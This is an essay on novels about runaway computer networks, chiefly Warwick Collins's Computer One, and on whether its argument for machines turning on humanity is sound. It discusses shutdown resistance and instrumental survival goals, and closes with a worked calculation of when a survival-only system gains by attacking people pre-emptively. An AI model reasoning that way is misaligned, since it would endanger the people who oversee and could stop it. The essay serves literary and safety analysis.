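# Novels about losing control of computer networks, and what they can teach about AI risk

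## What does it mean to lose control of a computer network, and why write fiction about it?

In science fiction about runaway computer networks, people let linked machines run a society and later find that they cannot correct or stop the machines. In *Computer One* (1993), by the British novelist Warwick Collins, a worldwide civil network instructed to maintain itself comes to treat humanity as a fault. Such stories are older than the electronic computer, and the fear behind them is even older. Samuel Butler described it in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

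Lawmakers now use the phrase "loss of control" too. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both place duties on AI developers concerning it. No society has lost control of the machines that supply its power, food and transport, and nobody could run the experiment, so anyone who wants to think about the event has to make part of it up. Novelists started early. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser, lists ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe and ends in 1993. Four of its thirteen dated entries credit a play or a piece of fiction. One is Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a self-spreading program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. The count makes fiction look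 somewhat better at prediction than it was, because Muehlhauser looked for early versions of ideas that later researchers took seriously and had no reason to list the stories that guessed wrong.

### Five terms

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop a system they depend on. A driver whose car slides on ice still has a steering wheel and a brake, but neither changes where the car goes. Car-safety regulators use "loss of control" for much the same thing, and aviation authorities use it for an aircraft that leaves its intended flightpath.

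Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control for AI. One disagreement is over whether the term covers cases where people could regain control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European code, which covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and doesn't specify whether they could recover it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues prefer a scale that runs from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging and costly to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and may mean extinction. The wide sense suits novels better because a plot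 can begin with a fixable mistake and end with an irreversible one.

Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether the machine has to do anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both people who passively cede control and systems that actively undermine it. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only systems that actively undermine it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classes over-dependence, where people forget how to survive without the system or cannot agree to switch it off, as accidental loss of control. Fiction about networks draws on both passive and active loss of control, often in the same story.

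An integrated network is a set of linked computers that act as one system and run physical services such as power, transport and factories. A supermarket chain has a small one. A sale at the till lowers the stock count, a low stock count triggers an order at the warehouse, and the order puts a pallet on tomorrow's lorry, possibly without anyone deciding to send it.

An off switch is any working means of stopping a system. It can be a button, like the red one on an escalator, or an agreed procedure. Gruetzemacher cites the rules by which regulators halt a stock market and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. A switch can work perfectly and still be hard to use. At the end of 1990, switching off the first web server would have switched off the entire web. Tim Berners-Lee had built the server at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and CERN's *A short history of the Web* reproduces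 the label it carried in red ink: "DO NOT POWER IT DOWN!!"

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with almost any other aim. A driver needs petrol whether the trip is to visit an aunt, deliver a parcel or rob a bank. Similarly, a machine needs to stay in operation whatever its task, because it can't complete any task while it is off. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists resistance to shutdown among the things that might be done by a "misaligned" system, one whose goals conflict with what its makers or users intended.

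A specification failure occurs when a system follows its instruction as written and causes harm because the instruction left out something people care about. For example, a satnav told to find the shortest route sends a lorry under a low bridge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the AI version "goal misspecification" and gives a laboratory case in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right, without making it right more often. A different fault can look the same from outside. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in one place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. A better instruction would have prevented the satnav's error but not this one, because the agent's instruction was sound and it had learned the wrong lesson from its training.

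### Arguments, thought experiments, scenarios and forecasts

A text about the future can be any of four things, and a reader should know which before deciding whether it succeeds.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints a 1970 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good against the idea that people could always cut the power to a very intelligent machine. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Whether the switch protects anyone therefore depends on the operators, and what matters is the machine's motives. A reader who wants to resist Good's argument has to deny one of its premises, for example that anybody would let the machine advise on staffing.

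A thought experiment is an imagined case that tests one idea while holding everything else fixed. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed one in which you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, he suggested, you would surely think of "helpful advice" that got you out. The case can be useful even if no such house will ever exist, but the prisoner has to resemble the machine it represents. That resemblance is open to doubt, because the prisoner wants to leave and the thought experiment includes no reason why a machine would.

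A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, meant to help people think and not only to entertain them. Gruetzemacher sketches one in which many AI systems compete automatically for energy or money, faster than people can step in, until the supply runs out. Each step in a scenario has to be possible and lead to the next, but the whole may still be improbable. Stix and colleagues plotted twelve published scenarios by how much harm they involve and how hard that harm would be to stop, but declined to estimate how likely any of them was.

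A forecast states that something will happen, preferably with a date and a probability, and it has to match what then happens. Experts disagree widely about loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough, given the stakes, to deserve attention now.

A novel can do several of these at once. Its premise may work as a thought experiment and its plot as a scenario, while its characters make arguments. The year in which it is set is seldom meant as a forecast, so getting that year wrong is a poor reason to criticize the author.

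### Machines as a rival species

Butler, a young Englishman, read Charles Darwin's *The Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand in 1859. The Press of Christchurch published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. In it, Butler argues that machines have advanced from the lever to the great steamship in far less time than plants and animals took to develop. People do the selecting, because a type of machine survives only if it is useful to them. They also keep adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he says will be to machines what intellect has been to people. Butler concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

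Butler did not expect the machines to be cruel. People would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people, and would probably live better for it, because machines would still need them for fuel, repairs and the building of new machines. That mutual need would last until machines could reproduce unaided, a prospect Butler treated as remote and rather funny. Even so, he then calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He replies to anyone who objects that this is impossible that the objection proves the servitude has already begun.

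The reply proves too much, since people cannot give up farming either, and that does not mean wheat rules them. But Butler did see that a system can become impossible to stop, even if it always follows instructions, because too many lives depend on it.

Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* follows the idea through Butler's later work and into the twentieth century. In an 1865 letter Butler tried the opposite view, that machines are extensions of the human body and improve the species that uses them. By his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he was gloomy again. Three of its chapters, "The Book of the Machines", describe machines as parasites that live off the human preference for material comfort, while human bodies weaken from disuse. The chapters also answer the objection that no engine gives birth to another. Bees help flowers reproduce, and only some members of an ant colony breed,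 so machines that other machines build may count as reproducing too. Butler compares a complicated machine to "a city or society". The rival species is now the whole industrial system, which is much closer to a network than the rival species in his 1863 letter.

Other writers took up the theme or reached it independently. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall described a mechanical brain of wheels and bands to a Cambridge debating club. It could learn, and could build slightly varied copies of itself that would be subject to natural selection. George Eliot wrote a dialogue on the subject in 1879. In S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), machines service themselves and design their own offspring. Military robots do the same in Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), and one character wonders whether they are the race that will come after man. Gruetzemacher notes that Alan Turing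 cited *Erewhon* the one time he wrote about machines taking control.

Most of these writers assumed the machines' rise was inevitable. Among the works Taylor and Dorin review, only Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) considers at length whether people might keep control of how the machines multiply. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and they acknowledge that the writers they review, most of them young white men, may lean towards dystopia.

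Calling machines a species gives a storyteller a motive for them, since species compete. It is weaker as an argument, because machines that people breed for usefulness should stay useful, as horses and dogs did. The danger starts when people stop selecting and maintaining the machines. Self-repair matters so much in these plots because a network that can repair itself no longer depends on people for upkeep, and that dependence was Butler's reason for machines to treat people kindly.

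### Computer networks in 1993

Picturing such a network took some imagination when Collins wrote. According to *Hobbes' Internet Timeline* (Zakon, 1997), the internet had about 1.3 million computers in January 1993 and just over 2 million in October. The web, the system of linked pages that runs on top of the internet, had 130 sites in June and 623 in December. Mosaic, the browser that made the web easy to use, came out early that year, and CERN released the web's software free of royalties on 30 April. But according to CERN, the web still made up only 1 per cent of internet traffic at the end of 1993. The rest was e-mail, file transfer and people logging in to distant computers. The first physical machine operated remotely over the internet was a toaster, shown at a trade fair in 1990.

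*Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, described computer systems as increasingly "embedded in physical processes, and interconnected". Its opening chapter named power delivery, communications and aviation among the things they controlled. The Los Angeles Times covered the committee's warning under the headline *Panel Fears 'Major Computer Disaster'*. In November 1988, a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, had struck about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

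The committee had in mind disasters caused by thieves, saboteurs, accidents and bad design. Collins had to imagine the separate systems joined into one worldwide network with a standing order of its own, and the danger coming from the network itself rather than from an intruder.

### Five questions for comparing the stories

The stories differ in period, technology and how serious they are, but five questions let us compare them.

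1. What was the system told to do? The answer shows whether the harm is a specification failure or whether somebody gave a wicked order.
2. What does it control? A machine that only gives advice has to persuade someone before it can do damage, whereas one that runs the power stations does not.
3. Why does it turn on people, or fail them? It may be pursuing an instrumental goal, obeying too literally or just breaking down.
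4. Why can people not stop it? Perhaps the off switch no longer works, or perhaps they could not survive using it.
5. What happens to the person who warns? This one is about the society in the story, and about whether it could have acted in time.

Butler's letter of 1863 already describes how people could lose control of machines. Each machine does an ordinary job, and nobody gives them a common instruction. Together they control whatever work people have handed over. They don't attack anyone, and they keep the human race much as people keep horses. People cannot stop the machines because they can no longer do without them. Cellarius, who gives the warning, leaves the subject to the local Philosophical Society and promises to help with it "at some future and indefinite period".

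## What happens in Warwick Collins's Computer One?

Butler expected machines to look after people because machines would need people for repairs. In *Computer One*, set early in the twenty-first century, a worldwide civil network of computers no longer needs people for this. It maintains itself and runs almost everything else on Earth, even the climate. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Computer One* (1997), a review of the American edition, the main problem left to humankind is how to fill its spare time. Publishers Weekly's *Computer One* (1997), a second review of that edition, lists production, transport and commerce among the things the network controls. People also get their facts from the network, which gives everybody the same authoritative answer, whereas sites on the real web constantly contradict one another.

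### The plot

The hero, Enzo Yakuda, is a biology professor on a Californian campus who is about to retire. He is a Zen Buddhist, but a lifetime of study has left him obsessed rather than calm. According to the publisher's summary, reproduced on the novel's Goodreads page, he believes he can prove that the network's self-repair function will lead to a confrontation with mankind.

Yakuda makes his case in an address to a symposium on leisure. He takes the idea of competition between living things from Charles Darwin. He also draws on Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian zoologist who argued in *On Aggression* (1963) that fighting between animals is an instinct that evolved because it was useful. Yakuda counts Computer One as a species because it can replicate itself, and he sees *Homo sapiens* as its main rival. He suggests that a sudden rise in the radioactivity of the atmosphere is the network's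 first step towards getting rid of humans. Radiation would be a practical weapon, since a dose that kills a person leaves most electronics working.

Only the radioactivity is evidence about Computer One itself. The network could be harmless even if Darwin and Lorenz were both right about animals.

Soon after the address, Yakuda is walking with a colleague when the mirrors of a solar power station turn toward them. The concentrated sunlight kills the colleague and burns Yakuda. In such a station, motors keep each mirror pointed at a receiver, where the heat makes steam for a turbine. The network already operates this equipment, so it can aim the mirrors at people and needs no other weapon.

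The people who rescue Yakuda are known as "externals". They belong to scattered groups that live underground, fear the network and avoid anyone who lives on the surface. They are receptive to his theory but slow to accept that they are in danger themselves. They change their minds when a virus wipes out a neighbouring group that had taken precautions against such an attack.

Yakuda and a team of specialists then race to find a way to attack the network. While they work, he has to watch it exterminate the society he came from, along with all animal and plant life. A rivalry between two species gives the network a motive to kill people, but not plants. The radioactivity may explain why the plants die too, because contaminated air harms more than one species, but then the network has chosen a remarkably wasteful method.

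The team finally disables Computer One with a "supervirus", this time a program rather than a disease. Yakuda and the others return to their base and discover what the Kirkus reviewer calls "an all-too-human tragedy". The reviewer doesn't reveal what happened, but the wording suggests that people caused it rather than the network.

The ending is hard to place on Stix and colleagues' scale of loss of control. The loss is not permanent, because Yakuda's side stops the machine, but by then almost everything worth saving has died.

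### Why the warning is dangerous

Yakuda can warn people only through the network, so any warning would also alert the network to what he has discovered about it.

According to the blurb of the American edition, Yakuda will inevitably bring about the annihilation of the human race by raising the alarm. In the 2019 blurb on Audible's *Computer One* page, he only "may" do so. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because speaking out is fatal only under certain conditions. The network has to be able to hear the warning and recognize that people who believe it are more likely to interfere with the network's operation. It also has to respond by pre-emption, which means acting against a possible threat before that threat has done anything, and it has to be quicker than the people it acts against. If any of these conditions failed, Yakuda could speak fairly freely. For example, if people could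 shut the network down within the hour, it would hardly matter that the network had been listening.

Keeping quiet isn't safe either, because Yakuda believes that the confrontation will come whatever he does. Silence would only gain him time, which is useful only to people who know that they have something to prepare for. The sensible course would be to tell a few capable people out of the network's hearing. The externals are such people, but he doesn't meet them until after his public speech has nearly got him killed.

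A warning could cause the disaster if the network is harmless until somebody alarms it. But the radioactivity suggests that the network has already started to poison the air, in which case Yakuda has much less to lose by talking. In the Kirkus summary, he mentions the radioactivity in his address, so it must have risen before he spoke. In the Publishers Weekly summary, he learns of the contamination and then finds that the network has marked him for death. On that evidence, the speech makes him a target and perhaps speeds up the extermination but does not cause it, so the blurb describes his fears better than it describes what happens to him.

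The speech is still the turning point of the plot. The novel is about people with too little to do until then, and about survivors in hiding afterwards. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Collins, Warwick* entry describes this change as a move into conspiracy plotting. The warning does nothing for the society that Yakuda addresses. It helps only indirectly, because the attempt to silence him brings him to the few people willing and able to fight. The attack is also better evidence for his theory than anything he could have said in a lecture, because a harmless network would have no reason to burn a professor who was about to retire.

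That evidence would convince Yakuda more readily than it would a stranger. Someone who hadn't heard the speech could blame the death on a faulty mirror and ask the network to investigate.

### The five questions

People want Computer One to run their services and repair itself. Nobody orders it to do harm, but the harm starts with the repairs. Collins explained the mechanism in his 1997 Prospect essay *Lock up your laptops*, where he argued that a system told to repair itself will also scan for possible malfunctions, and that its scan will include people who can still intervene. The plot is therefore about a specification failure, because the instruction did not say that human beings are not faults.

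The novel also contains a second explanation, rivalry between species, which is the one the 1997 reviewers reported. A maintenance program would have no reason to kill people who could not interfere with it, such as newborn babies or a tribe with no electricity, but a competitor for the same niche might kill them anyway. Computer One kills everybody, so rivalry fits the outcome better. Self-repair better explains how the trouble could begin, because it requires only an instruction that any engineer might write.

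The network controls nearly every physical service, so it does not have to persuade anyone, unlike Good's very intelligent machine, which had to talk its operators into bad staffing decisions. The mirrors belong to a power station that people built because they wanted electricity.

Computer One turns on people pre-emptively to protect an instrumental goal. It has to stay in operation to do its work, and humans might one day stop it. Yevgeniy Brikman's *'Computer One' by Warwick Collins* (2024), a short reader review, praises this reasoning and the idea that it is hard to tell aggression from an intelligent being's defence against a perceived threat. Brikman compares it to the "dark forest" theory, best known from the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin, in which civilisations in space destroy one another on discovery because none can be sure what the others intend. The comparison is limited because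 Liu's civilisations are strangers separated by light years, whereas Computer One has run the daily lives of its supposed enemies and should know that most of them are occupied with how to fill their free time.

People can't stop the network because nobody has built an off switch. Collins made the same point about the internet in his Prospect essay, arguing that somebody has to design and install a switch before an emergency. Shutting the network down earlier would have badly hurt a society that depended on it for production and transport, and politicians would have had to weigh that harm. Yakuda's team doesn't face that decision, because by the time the supervirus gives them a working switch, almost nobody is left who needs the electricity.

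The network tries to kill the man who gives the warning, and the people who already agree with him don't take him seriously enough. Unlike Cellarius, he then sees events prove him right.

### Warwick Collins

Collins was born in Johannesburg on 14 December 1948 and moved to England in 1959. His father wrote novels as Robin Cranford, one of which the apartheid government banned. Collins read biology at the University of Sussex, where his tutor was John Maynard Smith, a leading theoretical biologist. Yakuda's problem is similar to one Maynard Smith was studying in the 1970s, but with higher stakes. Maynard Smith was using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to explain when animals fight and when they back down.

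By Collins's account, he told Maynard Smith in 1975 that natural selection could not drive evolution. He argued that selection reduces variety by weeding out the types that do badly in a given environment, whereas the history of life shows variety and complexity increasing. He concluded that variation must drive evolution, since selection has nothing to act on until variation has occurred, and he wanted to look for a theory of variation. Maynard Smith would not support the project, and Collins gave up science.

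He made the quarrel public at the end of 1994, when he accused Maynard Smith in The Spectator of blocking publication of his ideas. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins replied in a letter to The Spectator, *Darwin was right* (1995), that Collins appeared to have "rediscovered the mutation" and that his supposedly new theory was ordinary Darwinism obscurely expressed. He also pointed out that Collins, by his own account, had not finished his degree at Sussex. Publishers' notes tend to leave this out. The Audible blurb calls Collins a "former evolutionary theorist", which wrongly suggests that he had a career in the field.

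Dawkins had the stronger scientific argument. Biologists already accept that variation has to come first. In the standard theory, mutation supplies variation and selection preserves the useful part, so complexity builds up over generations. The personal accusation is harder to judge. Dawkins had known Maynard Smith for a long time and defended his character, saying that he went out of his way to help students who disagreed with him, but Dawkins did not claim to have been present.

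Collins held to his view and in 2009 published *A Silent Gene Theory of Evolution*. In the bookseller NHBS's description of the book, natural selection is a major force but a "primarily negative" one, and the creative work falls to variation produced by "silent genes". This helps explain why the novel's hero relies on Darwin, although Collins had spent years disputing him. The plot needs only the negative part of natural selection, in which one species clears another out of its way, and Collins never doubted that part. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction links Yakuda's controversial speech to Collins's own public dissent. Collins's article in The Spectator came out after the novel, so if he modelled the speech on his own experience, he must have been thinking of his earlier dispute with his tutor.

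After science he designed yachts. He invented the tandem keel, which was meant to give a boat high performance without the usual deep draught. In the obituary *Eight Bells* (2013), the yacht designer Dave Hollom credits Collins as the main instigator of the British challenge for the 1987 America's Cup. Collins persuaded Admiral Sir Ian Easton to use his contacts at British Aerospace to raise the deposit at the last moment, and without it there would have been no challenge. Collins himself dropped out fairly early. Hollom remembers him as generous but easy to fall out with, and the two did not speak for many years. Collins's first novels, from 1990, were near-future thrillers set mainly at sea. He died on 10 February 2013, aged 64.

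Collins is easy to confuse with Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. Kevin Warwick's book *March of the Machines* came out in 1997, the year American critics reviewed *Computer One*. Both men warned that machines would displace people. Kevin Warwick predicted that they would enslave people, with human farms and perhaps human pets, but the computer in Collins's novel has no use for people, even as pets.

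### Publication and reception

No Exit Press, a small British publisher, released *Computer One* in paperback on 27 May 1993. According to the publisher's blurb on Audible, Collins wrote it in 1991. If that is correct, he finished the book about two years before the Mosaic browser came out.

Sources date the second edition, a hardcover from Marion Boyars, to either 1997 or 1998. It probably went on sale in autumn 1997 with 1998 on its title page, as publishers often do with books that appear late in the year. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives 1998. Author Wars' bibliographic page for *Computer One* gives 1997, and the same site lists Collins's new introduction as *Introduction to 1997 Edition of Computer One*. The Books.org catalogue entry gives 1998 as the imprint year and 1 September 1997 as the publication date. Kirkus Reviews covered the book in its issue of 15 September 1997,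 with a publication date of 1 November, and Publishers Weekly covered it on 3 November. The introduction is long and, according to the blurb, concerns the novel's "controversial origins". Sodalite, the publisher of the audiobook, also issued an ebook in 2019.

American reviewers were not very impressed. Kirkus Reviews found the story chilling but talky, and complained of "talking heads" and pontificating in the style of Ayn Rand, whose characters explain her philosophy in long speeches. Publishers Weekly considered the premise old, citing Fredric Brown's short story "Answer", and objected that Collins used exposition where he should have used setting and character. Its reviewer thought the novel read like the outline of a better one.

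The complaint about exposition is hard to answer, since so many readers have made it independently. Brikman, who gave the book three out of five, found the academic talk dry and the characters two-dimensional. He also noted that the only woman in the story never speaks and does nothing but have sex with two of the men. The complaint about the premise is weaker. Publishers Weekly described it as a sentient computer taking over the world, which was certainly not a new idea. But the plot works even if Computer One isn't sentient, and the reviewer didn't mention the self-repair instruction or the dilemma about the warning, which are the parts that take the most thought.

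The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, with the benefit of hindsight, judges the novel more favorably. It describes the novel's world run by computers and its population with too much leisure as early hints of motifs now common in stories about the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human understanding.

Ordinary readers like the book somewhat more than the reviewers did. Only 90 people have rated it on Goodreads, of whom 51 gave it four or five stars and 8 gave it one or two. One of them reports that the cover quotes Arthur C. Clarke, who created the murderous computer HAL, as saying that the book really scared him. Readers who comment on the technology disagree about whether it should scare anyone. An IT engineer with fifteen years' experience saw "profound" parallels with real developments and has never dared to read the novel again. Another reader thought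 the computing was so bad that it left them less worried about the internet than before.

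## Is the argument in Computer One sound?

The engineer who never dared to reopen *Computer One* and the reader who finished it less worried were reacting to the same argument. Collins stated it more plainly, without the novel's professor or solar mirrors, in his 1997 essay for Prospect.

### Collins's premises

Collins did not number his steps, but the essay contains six of them.

1. Machines will be able to do without people. Within 40 years, computers will run factories that make other computers, and they will control their own energy supply.
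2. Linked computers form one organism. When one computer can read everything in another as it happens, the two work as a single intelligence, which no human being has designed and nobody can predict from its parts.
3. An instruction to self-repair leads to self-defence. A system that looks for possible faults will examine the people around it, because they can still interfere with it.
4. No rule against harming people will hold, because computers that learn from experience keep revising what they know.
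5. The network and humankind occupy the same niche, and when two species do that, one usually ousts the other.
6. The network needs neither consciousness nor malice. A computer without consciousness could decide to eliminate people and have no conscience to stop it.

Collins concluded that the world had "at most two or three decades" of reasonable safety left, with increasing risk after that. The shorter period ended in 2017 and the longer one ends in 2027.

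The list gives the network two reasons to attack people, the repair instruction and the competition between species. Either would be enough, so an objection to one doesn't answer the other. But neither is a good reason for a network that wants to survive unless it can keep running without people afterwards.

### Can machines do without people?

Collins had already made some of these points in a Spectator article of 8 October 1994, "Not with a bang but a bleep". A week later the magazine printed two hostile letters. In one, Cahn (1994), a reader in Cambridge, objected that computers may design microcircuits but cannot make them. People copy the circuit masks, cut the metal and mould the plastic.

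Collins later replied, in effect, by forecasting a "closed loop" of manufacture by 2037, which would prove Cahn wrong. In 2026 Cahn is still right, because people mine the ore, build the chip plants and repair the machines inside them.

The objection is stronger than Cahn made it look. Until machines can build and repair other machines, a network that wiped out humankind would lose the people who maintain it, and any network able to plan the attack should be able to realize this. Butler gave the same dependence as his reason for predicting that machines would treat people kindly. But the dependence protects people only while it lasts, and engineers are paid to reduce it.

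### One organism or many computers?

The other hostile letter, *Switching off* (Partridge, 1994), was a parody by a professor of computer science at Exeter. He claimed that the real menace was vacuum cleaners, because they are single-minded, are all connected by the National Grid, and might, with further progress, develop a collective wish to rid the world of dust, dirt and crumbs. He suggested that new models should run on batteries as a precaution.

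The joke has a serious point. Two vacuum cleaners on one circuit share only electricity. Computers on the internet do share information, but they serve millions of owners who want different things. A bank's computer and a thief's computer may be connected for hours without becoming one organism. Collins replied that the letter was above average for a computer scientist, but did not answer its objection.

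The novel avoids the difficulty because Collins gives the world one civil network with one standing instruction. That is a fair premise for a thought experiment, but it leaves the people in the story without machine allies. Andrew (1999), reviewing a similar warning by Kevin Warwick in *In the Mind of the Machine*, pointed out that the real contest would be between breakaway machines and people helped by loyal machines. He thought this made a takeover rather less likely. He worried more that people would depend on machines that seemed reliable and then run into an unforeseen bug.

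Collins's evidence that networks can be unpredictable is the Wall Street crash of 1987. In his account, investors had assumed computers would trade shares faster and more accurately than people, but once selling gathered enough momentum, the connected computers sold still more and fed the panic. He says only a human decision to close the markets prevented further damage. He does not say how much of the selling came from computers and how much from frightened people.

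Even by his account, the crash supports only part of his argument. It shows that many machines, each following a sensible rule, can together produce a result nobody wanted. But those machines worked for competing investors and had no common aim, so the crash is poor evidence that a network becomes a single mind and no evidence that a network would defend itself. According to Collins, the crash also ended because somebody switched the machines off.

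### From self-repair to self-defence

Ordinary maintenance software already predicts faults. A data centre may have a program that detects when a disc is beginning to fail and moves its files elsewhere. The program stores only a list of discs and a few measurements for each. It has no data about the cleaner who might trip over the cable, and it can't take any action that would affect him.

To turn that program into Computer One, a designer would have to add planning and unlimited scope. Planning is the ability to work out what would follow from actions that nobody has listed in advance. Unlimited scope means that the program may treat anything in the world as a cause of failure and anything the network controls as a tool. A program that could plan within a narrow scope might order too many spare discs, while one with unlimited scope but no planning might send endless alarms about cleaners.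 Collins's argument needs both properties, and self-repair does not imply either.

Even a planner with unlimited scope would have easier ways to avoid being unplugged than killing everyone on Earth. It could lock the door, fit a second power supply or keep a copy of itself in another country. The network would choose to kill everyone only if these easier methods left some risk and it placed no value on human lives.

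Collins considered a rule against harming people, like the law built into Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, but thought that newer computers made such rules unreliable. Neural networks, which learn from examples and deal in weighted "maybes", revise what they know as they go along, so he was right that instructions to them are not absolute. But this also weakens his own argument. If experience can override an instruction not to harm people, it can also override an instruction to self-repair, and his argument needs the computer to lose the first instruction but keep the second.

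### Competition for a niche

Collins borrowed the idea of a niche from evolutionary biology, where it explains what happens when two species need the same scarce thing. He argued that artificial intelligence shares the human niche because it turns up in every part of human life. That doesn't follow, because gut bacteria also turn up wherever there are people, and most of them do no harm. Humans and AI share a niche in the relevant sense only if both need something that cannot supply them both.

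The idea that all the linked computers make up one organism also conflicts with the rest of the argument. Natural selection works on populations in which some individuals leave more descendants than others. If there is only one organism, there is nothing to select. Animals fight for survival largely because they descend from animals that did, and a network built once by engineers has no such ancestry.

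Collins also compared the change to mammals replacing the dinosaurs. However, mammals spread after an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs, and did not drive them out themselves.

His comparison works better as an argument that consciousness is irrelevant. Mammals did not have to resemble dinosaurs to take their place, and a network would not have to feel anything to run power stations or shut them down. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the point more generally. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi. Lacking human feelings would not by itself make a machine dangerous, since it would also lack ambition and resentment, but we would have fewer of the usual reasons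 to expect mercy from it.

The only part of the niche argument that remains is that a network that kept growing might eventually compete with people for land and electricity. Whether it kept growing would depend on its goals, which we can't infer from evolution.

### The off switch

Cahn's main objection was simply that people can use a finger to switch a computer off or break its connection to distant computers. He compared the switch to an anaesthetic, or to "reversible murder", and thought people were quite safe as long as they could use it.

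In *Digit dig*, Collins (1994) ridiculed the idea that one man's finger could turn off a huge network controlling power stations and hospitals. He wrote that Cahn must have a remarkable digit, and that only lack of space prevented him from suggesting what to do with it.

The insult hides the fact that Cahn had mentioned cutting connections. People can make a network less dangerous without stopping all of it at once. Engineers could disconnect the power stations and leave the rest running, if somebody still knew how to operate a power station by hand. So the dispute is partly about staff training, because Cahn is right if a society has kept those skills and Collins is right otherwise.

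By 1997 Collins had a better answer. He invited readers to "switch off" the internet there and then. They could not, because nobody had installed a switch. People will only install one if they agree that there is a danger, and they must also agree on whether a national or an international authority may use it. Many will object because they value the freedom to communicate without interference.

The essay's strongest argument is that a society that relies on a network for food and power should plan how to stop it. This doesn't depend on the ideas about niches, organisms or self-repair, because society would need the plan even if the only thing that ever went wrong was a bug.

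Collins's remedy has a timing problem that the essay does not mention. On his own premises, a network that scans for threats would detect people building a switch, and would probably detect the political argument about it several years earlier. Yakuda faces the same problem in the novel. People would therefore have to build the switch before the network can resist, when few voters will see a need for it.

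### Survival as a means to other ends

In Collins's novel, somebody tells the network to look after itself, but later theorists argued that a system could start doing so without being told. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with harmless goals can still do harm. He listed several "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers deliberately counteract them.

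In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also want more computing power and energy to help it play, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Bostrom more carefully treated survival as an instrumental goal that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue an instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

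The theory repairs one of the faults in Collins's argument. Whatever goal the system ends up with will give it some reason to survive, so the argument no longer depends on a single instruction that learning might gradually erase. The theory also implies that the danger is harder to remove. Engineers could delete Collins's instruction to self-repair, or limit it to a list of parts, but they could not remove all of the network's goals without stopping it from doing its job.

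Collins's instruction is also worse than an ordinary goal because a network ordered to maintain itself could not accept a replacement. A network whose only goal was to deliver electricity could accept one that delivered it better. Bostrom notes that software that can copy itself or move to another machine may not need to preserve any particular body, as long as its goal survives.

Bostrom thought that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate potential threats, and that humans could be among them. But he added that a system unsure whether other powerful systems exist has to allow for what they might do, and he admitted that we do not fully understand how this would change its reasons. This qualification is close to Andrew's point about loyal machines.

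An agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Collins's conclusion requires showing that a system would want to survive so much, and care about people so little, that it would accept the end of humankind in order to survive.

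### When does it pay to attack first?

A small calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose a system values only its own survival, scoring 1 if it is still running at the end of some period and 0 if not. If it leaves people alone, they have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down each year. If it attacks them now, it has a 95 per cent chance of success, after which nothing will threaten it again. If the attack fails, people destroy it.

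The chance of lasting *n* years by waiting is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99^n. The attack offers 0.95 whatever the period. The two are equal when

n = ln 0.95 / ln 0.99 ≈ 5.1 years.

The system does better to attack than to wait only over a longer period. Over 50 years, its chance is 95 per cent if it attacks and 60.5 per cent if it waits. Even a less reliable attack would be better than waiting, as long as its chance of success was above 60.5 per cent.

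| Yearly risk of shutdown if the system waits | Period | Survives by waiting | Survives by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years | 95.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 50 years | 60.5% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50 years | 95.1% | 95% |
| 10% | 5 years | 59.0% | 95% |

The last row could describe the network after a public warning. If a speech like Yakuda's raised the yearly risk from 1 to 10 per cent, the attack would become the better choice for any period longer than about six months.

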